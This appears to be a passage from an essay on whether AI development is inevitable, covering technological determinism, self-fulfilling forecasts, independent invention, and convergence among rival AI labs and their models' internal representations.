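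In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *AI as Normal Technology* that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They also said that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, since an attacker has no organisation to retrain. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. They think attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands are brittle, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. They are therefore fairly close to Barnett and colleagues on the spread of the technology itself, but differ in thinking that people still have many chances to decide how to use it.

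### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, thinks people can also influence what gets built. In *Technocalvinism*, he names the Mechanize founders' position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though they could have built handcarts. Either they passed over the best solution, or there was more than one good way to move goods.

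Drago's main proposal is differential technological development, or speeding up some technologies relative to others to change the order in which they arrive. His best example is renewable energy. For decades solar power could not compete with coal, but governments subsidised it because they foresaw the harm from fossil fuels. The subsidies worked because solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The price has fallen by roughly a fifth for each doubling of total production, so after seven doublings it is about 21 percent of what it was (0.8⁷). Governments that paid for early panels therefore made later ones cheap sooner. Renewables have become competitive, although Drago exaggerates when he says they supply close to half of all electricity. The figure is about a third.

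Barnett and colleagues could answer that cheap solar power would have come anyway. That may be true, but a few decades make a large difference to how much carbon people burn first. They have a better reply to Drago's hope that companies will build AI tools that keep workers competitive instead of machines that replace them. A solar panel only has to make the same electricity as a coal plant at a similar price, whereas an AI that needs a human partner has to compete with one that doesn't. If the human adds cost without improving the work, a subsidy would have to continue indefinitely. Drago partly recognises this, and urges people to build such tools now, while ordinary workers still have money to spend on them.

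He also argues that AI itself arrived early because of choices people made. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a profit. Because few people can do the most advanced research, those who can have unusual influence over what companies build.

This raises a wider objection to the picture of humanity as a stream. If 10,000 people have equal influence and choose independently, their differences mostly cancel out. The average varies only 1/√10,000, or 1 percent, as much as one person's choice does. But if one of them has half the influence, the average weighted by influence varies at least 50 percent as much. Individuals have sometimes had this kind of outsized influence. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged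 that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war.

Petrov's decision may have determined whether technology would continue to develop, but it has no bearing on the order in which surviving societies invent things. His case is stronger evidence against certainty about the future than against a common path of development. In AI, a handful of companies and governments make the most important decisions, so their choices will not average out. They may still make similar choices if they all face the same competition.

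Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* accepts much more of the Mechanize founders' determinism and draws the opposite lesson. Keller thinks the way people produce things largely explains what kind of society they have. Rice farmers have to share irrigation, for example, while wheat suits independent family farms. Ploughs reward physical strength, so societies that farmed with hoes gave women more valuable work and were less patriarchal. Governments today depend on their citizens' labour, so a determinist has reason to fear for the citizens if AI ends that dependence.

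Keller adds that the way a society reaches an outcome can matter as much as the outcome. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's partition displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller does not want to stop American AI and worries that people will die if cures come late. But speeding AI up gives society less time to prepare, and Keller thinks those who do it should defend that choice rather than call it inevitable.

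### How reactions to AI could change its path

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) tries to explain how such turning points arise. He criticises stories of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI slowly takes over work, culture and government while people barely resist. He thinks these stories leave out how societies react, and he describes several social mechanisms that could divert or reverse the trend.

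People respond to what they believe AI is doing, even if they are wrong, so they may vote or strike against AI over layoffs that bad management caused. Those who depend on AI companies for a living could form a bloc to defend them, and those who lose their jobs could form another to oppose them. Early decisions can also be hard to undo, such as the British Parliament's 1846 choice between rival railway gauges. AI companies are now making early decisions of their own, including which models to release openly and what rules to train into them. Different political systems will make different choices, so AI may spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it.

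History gives this view some support. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in southern England in 1830 had more success than the better-known Luddites. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the machines did not return on the old scale for some time. But machines eventually threshed England's grain, so the labourers only delayed mechanisation in their region. Jedlička shows that many branches are possible but gives no way to tell how likely each one is. He also admits that he hasn't worked out the conditions in which each mechanism would be decisive.

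Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. It could happen before the technology arrives and could even prevent it from arriving. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest and slow regulation don't count. If he is right, expecting a takeoff could be one of the main influences on whether it happens.

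### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his example, if enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails.

A technology forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, although it need not be false at first. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead. From the early 1990s the chip industry used this forecast, known as Moore's law, as a timetable. It published roadmaps of what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve, and by when, to keep to the trend. Companies that made equipment for chip factories had good reason to meet those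 dates, because their customers and rivals were planning to. Physics still set limits, and from about 2005 heat stopped processors' clock speeds from rising as they had before.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found the same process in weapons. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he studied the guidance of American nuclear missiles, whose typical error fell from a few kilometres in the late 1950s to about 100 metres in the 1980s. MacKenzie argued that accuracy kept improving because people expected it to and therefore kept paying for it, though many saw the improvement as the technology's natural trajectory. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos, which required great accuracy, and laboratories promised improvements to keep their funding. Airlines used similar guidance instruments but had little use for extra accuracy once a plane could find its airport, so they paid for cheaper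 and more reliable instruments instead, and civil navigation developed in that direction.

In arms races, people also act on what they believe about their rivals. In the late 1950s many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in response.

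There is direct evidence of a similar effect in AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that December. The former OpenAI employees who later founded Anthropic gave a related reason, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The belief that AI was inevitable helped to create two of the companies now racing to build it. Google was already working on AI, so the belief probably affected how many companies competed and how fast they moved more than whether anyone would try to build it.

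Governments have made similar claims. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) recounts a 2022 study in which Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this reinforces itself, because governments that have invested on the strength of a promise then need it to come true. But the documents show only what governments said, and those governments might have spent the money anyway for growth or defence.

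We can judge how much a belief matters by asking whether people would act the same way without it. In 2015 OpenAI had no product and no prospect of quick revenue, so belief in AGI explains much of its founders' behaviour. AI companies now have large revenues, and an investor who doubted that superintelligence would ever come might still fund the next model, so the belief may have mattered most in starting the race.

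### Warnings that defeat themselves

Popper also wrote about how predictions affect events, which he called the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped to bring it about. Popper noted that a prediction can also prevent the event. Before the year 2000, for example, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. It can be hard to tell from such an outcome whether the warning worked or was false. In this case it may have been partly exaggerated, because little also went wrong in some countries that had spent much less.

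Suppose a forecaster announces a probability b for some event and everyone believes it. In a race, belief makes the event more likely, so the true probability might be 0.2 + 0.6b. If people respond by trying to prevent the event, it might be 0.8 − 0.6b. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right in both cases, but a forecast of 0.9 produces a true probability of 0.74 in the race and 0.26 in the other case. The forecaster is overconfident in both societies, but will probably seem right in the first and wrong in the second. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can often allow for this effect and still publish a correct forecast, but only by knowing how people will react.

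How companies and governments react to a forecast of superintelligence depends largely on whether they see it as a prize or a disaster, and on whether they can act together. A company that believes superintelligence is near and cannot trust its rivals has a reason to hurry, even if it fears the result. A group of governments with the same belief could prevent superintelligence from being built, but only if they had a workable remedy and enough time to apply it. So a warning that persuades everyone may still speed up a race if nobody can coordinate a response.

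A warning published in November 2026 could either slow AI development or speed it up. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports that Wang also called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety remains in question. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A call for a ban does not slow development by itself, and rival companies could take the same warning as a reason to spend more. The warning will have begun to make its own forecast less likely if governments pass binding limits or companies delay planned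 work, but it will have had the opposite effect if companies order more chips and bring their plans forward.

The AI Futures Project makes its forecast on the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but this covers only one of the ways the forecast could influence AI development. If its warnings persuade governments to slow AI down, the condition fails and the forecast no longer applies. But if companies speed up to beat their rivals because of its early dates, the condition still holds, and the forecast will look accurate partly because companies believed it.

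## Whether independent invention shows a fixed order of discovery

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow from what people already know, in roughly the same order whoever makes them. As evidence, they cite how often people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, which may seem odd if people's choices shape technology.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. At least six men, for example, claimed to have run the first electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. They concluded that an invention will come if its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

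Robert Merton went further. In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He had a good argument, which was that scientists usually drop a project when somebody else publishes the result, so many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by another if the first had been slower. Other people later made the discoveries that the chemist Henry Cavendish left unpublished.

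But if every discovery made only once counts as an interrupted double, no discovery can count against the theory. Merton was also more cautious than many who quote him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders tried to save money by paying only one team per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

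### How often people duplicate each other's work

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that more than one person made independently, but the list doesn't show how common such cases are because it leaves out inventions that had only one inventor. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that counted both kinds, most of which found low rates. In a 1966 survey of American scientists, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In a database where biologists confidentially submit protein structures before publication, Hill and Stein found that separate teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9 percent of cases. Rival inventors disputed only about 0.02 percent of American patents.

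In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) found a much higher rate among famous inventions. He looked for rivals to about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases somebody else had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 cases somebody else had succeeded or come close. Potter had to make many judgement calls about independence. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

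These results are compatible, because important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on structures that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, and the others received 17. Clancy shows how much this matters over time. If the chance that somebody else makes an abandoned discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). At 10 percent a year, it is 12 percent (0.9²⁰). Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly secure but the branches and twigs are not. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance people recognize only afterwards.

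Wars have separated scientists for long enough to give a rough test of whether discoveries follow a fixed order. During the First World War, scientists cited papers from the enemy side 85 percent less often, and the two sides' topics grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that no American could help with, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked a great deal on such problems. But the two sides also duplicated some major results. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) counts among them Cook's theorem, a foundation of the theory of computational difficulty. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in the Soviet Union in 1973.

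### Price's apples

Frequent duplication does not show that people find everything there is to find. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why in 1963 with a picture of an orchard. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples, all at the same moment. Each apple gets one hand on average, but some get several and others none. The Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly k people reach for a particular apple when the average is λ:

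P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

If an average of one person reaches for each apple (λ = 1), the chance that nobody reaches for a given apple is e^(−1), or 37 percent. The chance that exactly one person does is also 37 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 26 percent. Merton had collected 179 discoveries made by two people, 51 by three and 17 by four. Price's orchard model gives 184, 61 and 15, which is close for such a crude one.

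The pickers missed over a third of the apples, but an observer who saw only the apples they found might conclude that apples are bound to be found, because about 42 percent of those (0.26/0.63) had more than one finder. The share of known discoveries with more than one finder equals 1 − λ/(e^λ − 1), where λ is the average number of finders per possible discovery, including those nobody made. We can solve this equation for λ and then calculate the share that people missed.

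| Sample | Share with more than one finder | Implied average λ | Implied share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein's protein structures | 2.9 percent | 0.06 | 94 percent |
| Potter's inventions, successes and near-successes | 38 percent | 0.9 | 41 percent |
| Potter's inventions, any serious effort or design | 55 percent | 1.4 | 24 percent |

The last column is not a measurement, because it assumes that every discovery is equally easy and that people keep looking after somebody succeeds. If the orchard had another 1,000 apples behind a wall where nobody looks, the numbers of doubles and triples would stay the same, but the missed share would rise from 37 to 68 percent. We can't tell the two orchards apart from records of successful inventions. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), which models mathematical proofs in the same way, notes that the sample leaves out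 theorems nobody has proved.

A determinist could reply, with good reason, that people try more than once. If the pickers return for t rounds, the share of apples they have missed falls to e^(−t), which is 5 percent after three rounds and under 1 percent after five. So almost every discovery missed at first is eventually made.

The delay depends on the length of a round. At Clancy's rate of 10 percent a year for important ideas, one round takes about nine and a half years and five take about 47. At 2 to 3 percent a year, five rounds take roughly 160 to 250 years. The reply also assumes that every apple is within reach. If half of them get an average of only 0.05 hands per round, the pickers will still have missed 39 percent of the whole crop after five rounds.

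Even if the pickers find every apple, the model doesn't support a fixed order. They can pick ten equally accessible apples in 3,628,800 different orders, all equally likely. In real research, prerequisites rule out some orders and differences in difficulty make others unlikely, but these are separate reasons to expect an order, and counting duplicates doesn't strengthen them.

### Two famous pairs

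Barnett and colleagues cite the process manufacturers still use to make aluminium as one example of independent invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Neither knew of the other's work.

However, Hall and Héroult shared a good deal of knowledge. The French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville had produced aluminium in the 1850s and written a book about it, which Héroult read as a teenager. Hall learned about the metal from an American professor who had studied in Germany. Both knew that a cheap process would make a fortune, and new generators had just made large electric currents affordable. Héroult's process first went mainly into alloys such as aluminium bronze, while Hall's company sold the pure metal, but the chemistry was the same. Their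 independent discoveries are good evidence that somebody would have found the process at about that time without Hall, but not that a civilisation without European chemistry would have found it.

The telephone is a weaker example. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention. The designs differed more than Barnett and colleagues suggest when they call them almost identical. Bell's application mainly described a device in which the voice moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet, producing a varying current. In Gray's, the voice moved a rod in a liquid to vary the resistance of a circuit, a method Bell mentioned only briefly. When Bell first sent intelligible speech, in March, he used a liquid transmitter much like Gray's. Historians still argue over whether he had seen Gray's papers,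 so the best-known case of independent invention may not have been fully independent. Potter was also unsure whether Gray had seriously tried to build a telephone or had only described one.

Bell and Gray both reached the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) argues that lists of multiple inventions show only that others could have replaced Edison, given what Western engineers knew about electricity. For him, the more important question is whether other cultures would have made the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and he thinks they would not have. An invention requires people to gain knowledge of nature, turn it into a technique and then choose to use that technique, and Mokyr thinks history could have gone differently at each step.

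Mokyr is right that Hall and Héroult cannot settle this question, but his own answer claims more than his evidence supports. He treats places that rejected or never absorbed Western technology, such as North Korea and parts of Papua New Guinea, as a rough picture of a world without the West. A few decades or centuries in such places, some of which had governments that punished contact with outsiders, can't show what humanity would have discovered in another five thousand years.

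### Societies without contact

Societies that developed separately would be better evidence, because they did not share a scientific literature, but it is hard to know which ones were separate. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented statistics on the marriage customs of some 350 peoples. Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently, rather than borrowing them or inheriting them from shared ancestors. Anthropologists now call this objection Galton's problem, and Boas's later warning about borrowed customs was a version of it.

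Correlation between societies reduces the evidence their inventions provide. Under a standard formula, n societies with a correlation of r between each pair carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten societies with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or fewer than two, independent societies. The same caution applies to AI companies that reach similar results at about the same time.

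Barnett and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish, whose ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years. But they say that both peoples "utilized the concept of zero" among the things each had "independently developed". The Spanish got zero from Indian mathematicians, through scholars writing in Arabic who brought it west to medieval Spain. In the Americas, the clearest early zeros come from the calendars of the Maya and their neighbours, and the Aztecs' everyday numerals generally had no zero. So zero was invented independently at least twice, in India and in Mesoamerica. The Spanish also got their alphabet, iron and wheat from other peoples. In many respects they had the combined inventions of most of Europe and Asia, so the comparison is closer to comparing two cases than to surveying many civilisations.

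The wheeled toys of ancient Mexico, which Drago mentioned, also fit their argument badly. The lack of oxen or horses may explain why people there didn't build carts, but the wheel still became a major technology in one hemisphere and a toy in the other.

The Inca are harder still to fit into a single sequence. In the early sixteenth century they ruled perhaps ten million people along some 4,000 kilometres of the Andes, without iron, wheeled vehicles or any script that scholars recognise. Officials recorded censuses and taxes on knotted cords. A knot's position showed whether it stood for units, tens or hundreds, and an empty position meant zero. A determinist can fairly say that large states seem to need records and that the cords did the job of writing. But a determinist who says this has to give up Barnett and colleagues' claim that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

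People in the Americas and the Old World independently took up farming, built cities and formed states with rulers, taxes and monuments. That is hard to explain as luck, and it is the best evidence that some broad outcomes are likely wherever conditions allow them. But states appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC and in Mesoamerica almost three thousand years later.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the most ambitious attempt to show a common order in *Convergence* (2010). With a statistician's help, he compared the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations from an archaeologist's catalogue had appeared separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. The orders had a correlation of 0.93 across these three regions, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. The correlation was 0.85 when he added the Americas, where people had made 22 of the innovations.

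These figures are high, but they still allow considerable variation. If Kelly used an ordinary rank correlation, two lists of 53 items can reach 0.93 even when the position of a typical item differs by five or six places between them. The catalogue also includes only innovations that all three regions made, so it cannot show that regions tend to make the same ones. Grouping Australia with east Asia hides one of the largest differences, since Aboriginal Australians never built cities or states. Simple prerequisites also explain much of the order, since weaving, for example, requires thread.

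People around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before they made pottery. This contradicts Kelly's claim that pottery always comes before metalwork, one of the sequences he says never vary despite having no obvious cause. Smelting, however, has usually followed pottery, probably because potters had already learned to produce great heat.

### Inventions that came late

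People have often overlooked possible inventions for a long time, which should be rare if inventions appear soon after they become possible. In a passage quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter describes the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The science and equipment behind it existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them in the 1950s. The delay can be much longer for simple inventions. The flying shuttle, which let one weaver make wide cloth quickly, needed only wood, cord and a little metal, but John Kay patented it in 1733, thousands of years after people began weaving. René Laennec invented the stethoscope only in 1816, when he rolled up some paper to listen to a patient's heart.

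Barnett and colleagues could answer that something less visible was missing, such as demand for cheap cloth or doctors' interest in the sounds of the chest. That may be true, but if historians can add a missing condition whenever an invention is late, then "soon after it becomes possible" means only "soon after everything it needed was there", which is true of every invention and helps nobody predict the next one. Barnett and colleagues' claim about GPT-4 is better because it names a condition, enough computing power, that people can measure separately. However, one case with a two-year gap is a weak test.

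### Replaying the tape

Both sides also argue by analogy with evolution. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were replayed, any small early change would send evolution down a completely different path. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied many of the fossils Gould wrote about, disagreed. Unrelated animals have repeatedly evolved similar bodies and senses, and he argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that a replay would produce much the same kinds of creature, including something like humans.

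Barnett and colleagues agree with Conway Morris and cite the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. The camera-like design did evolve separately in each lineage, but both inherited light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that control eye development from a common ancestor, so the two cases are not fully independent, which is Galton's problem again. The designs also differ, since the nerve fibres of a vertebrate's eye run in front of its light-sensitive cells and create a blind spot, which an octopus doesn't have.

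Biologists have since replayed evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the same bacterium in identical conditions. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, as Conway Morris might have expected. But after more than 30,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability reappeared much more readily from later samples than from early ones. Earlier mutations with no obvious connection to citrate had made it possible.

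Unlike bacteria, inventors can look ahead, copy a good idea and abandon a bad one before building it. This should make technology converge more than biological evolution does. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy suspects that major technologies would tend to appear eventually if history ran again. But he also thinks that earlier events strongly affect later ones, and that policy can probably change the timing, sequence and details a lot.

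### What duplicated inventions imply for AI

AI that can do most jobs is among the inventions that people are most likely to duplicate, because its value is obvious in advance and many well-funded groups are trying to build it. If such AI is possible and one company gives up, the record of past inventions is a good reason to expect another to succeed. This supports the claim that such AI will come, but only while many people keep trying, and Merton's warning about paying for a single team also applies here. The record cannot show that such AI is possible, because lists of multiple inventions include only things that somebody invented.

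Duplication is weaker evidence about when an invention will arrive. If a rival is a few months behind the leader, losing the leader would delay the invention by a few months, but the gap doesn't show how long either will take to finish. Lists of past inventions would have looked just as persuasive to someone forecasting fusion power in 1955, and it is still not in commercial use.

Inventors tend to agree on the general idea but differ in how they carry it out. Kelly accepts this, though he believes in inevitability. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, shapes and currents, and Kelly regards the electric bulb as inevitable but none of its particular designs. Those differences hardly matter for a light bulb, but for AI they might include a system's goals and whether people can correct it.

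Kelly's best example concerns the effects of a discovery. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently worked out the formula for how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. They wrote it differently and made different assumptions. Four teams largely ignored it as mere theory, while the other two used it in their experiments, and only one of those two helped to build a bomb.

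## Whether AI research converges on one design

Rival AI companies often build similar systems within months of each other. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) recounts. Barnett and colleagues could see this as more evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. But AI companies also read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, so they may be following one another toward a design that none of them had to choose.

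### Rivals a few months apart

The easiest gap to measure is the one between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind on average.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures each open model's lag by counting the days from the first closed model that scored at least as well to the day the open model became available to download. By this method, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grew because nobody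 had released a better open model since.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimated that open models trailed the leaders by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Some open models may look closer to the leaders than they are because their developers tuned them to public tests.

A short gap shows that followers can catch up quickly, but not that they would have arrived at the same design on their own. Nearly all of them start from the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Followers also learn from seeing a rival succeed. OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, but once it had shown that such a model worked, other companies knew what to look for.

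Some followers may have copied more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to ＠IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), the White House stepped up its accusations in July 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, and that Chinese companies are very good at building models the way American companies do. If so, Moonshot did not need illicit distillation to get its results, but it still learned from the same public research as everyone else.

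Whether companies copy results or reach them independently affects how much it would matter if the leading companies stopped. Suppose a company needs four months to reproduce a result it has seen, but two years to reach it without help. Observers will measure a gap of four months, but without the leader the result might arrive up to two years later.

### Two proofs on one day

AI systems have also recently made the same discovery at almost the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released, about four hours apart, AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The closely related determinant is easy to calculate, but the conjecture states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster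 than any polynomial in the size of the table.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress the calculation in some way and then use diagonalization, a very old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. It shows that, for a table with n rows, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound rules out a polynomial number of steps, because a polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and any power of log n above 1 eventually overtakes k log n.

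Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, a research programme that the computer scientist Ketan Mulmuley had developed for this kind of question. The two AI systems thus took similar routes, which differed from that of the human specialists. This may have been the easiest route, as a determinist would expect, or models with similar training may try similar things first. Two proofs are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

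Release dates are also poor evidence of when somebody found a result, because a company can hold a finished proof until a rival publishes. In October, both companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. They announced it hours apart on 26 October. This case is better evidence of timing because Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that each company dated its model's discovery to 16 October. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the proofs as almost identical.

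Even if both discoveries were inevitable, there was little reason to expect them on the same day. If each company was certain to succeed within the same 60 days, with every day equally likely and the two dates independent, the chance of a match was 1 in 60. Either the match was luck or something linked the dates, such as both companies giving the problem to new models of similar strength at about the same time. People had worked on the hypothesis for 27 years without refuting it, so the case suggests that sufficiently capable models will soon solve such problems whoever owns them. But it is little evidence of whether different kinds of AI would solve them in the same way.

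### When GPT-4 became possible

Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to estimate that GPT-4 became possible in 2020, but that revenue reflects chips owned by thousands of buyers, and a training run needs many chips in one place. By widely reported estimates, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for roughly three months to train GPT-4. The A100 came out in 2020. Its predecessor, on sale from 2017, had about 40 percent of its peak speed for this work, so a developer would have needed some 62,000 of the older chips for the same run. Whether anyone could have trained GPT-4 before 2020 depends partly on how much they were willing to spend.

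Better methods also reduce the computing power needed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), co-written by two of Mechanize's founders, Besiroglu and Erdil, estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so a developer using the methods of 2020 would have needed about eight times as much computing power as OpenAI used in 2022, and the chips for that may not have been available in 2020.

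This correction helps the claim that inventions come soon after they become possible, because it makes the gap shorter than two years. But it also makes the claim harder to use in a forecast, because predicting when a model will become possible requires predicting the methods as well as the chips, and methods depend on what researchers choose to study.

The case also doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI. Google had invented the transformer and had plenty of computing power, yet it announced its first model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. By then it was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT. Without that pressure it might have taken longer, though probably not decades.

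### Whether models come to represent the world alike

AI systems might also converge internally, whatever their developers intend. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality.

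Huh and colleagues compared two models by taking each item in a collection, finding the items that each model placed nearest to it, and calculating what share of these neighbours the models had in common. If each list has ten neighbours and two appear on both, the score is 0.2. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

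The highest score in this second experiment was 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours among a thousand items. The resemblance was therefore much greater than chance, though most of the neighbours still differed.

Huh and colleagues expect AI models' representations to converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions. But they admit that the same trend could arise because researchers want humanlike AI and all use similar hardware. They also think that systems built for a single purpose might not converge.

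Later researchers have disputed how much of the trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures of similarity give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to measure the scores chance would produce, then corrected for them. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still matched to a significant degree on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

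In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the overall convergence. They consider that question open.

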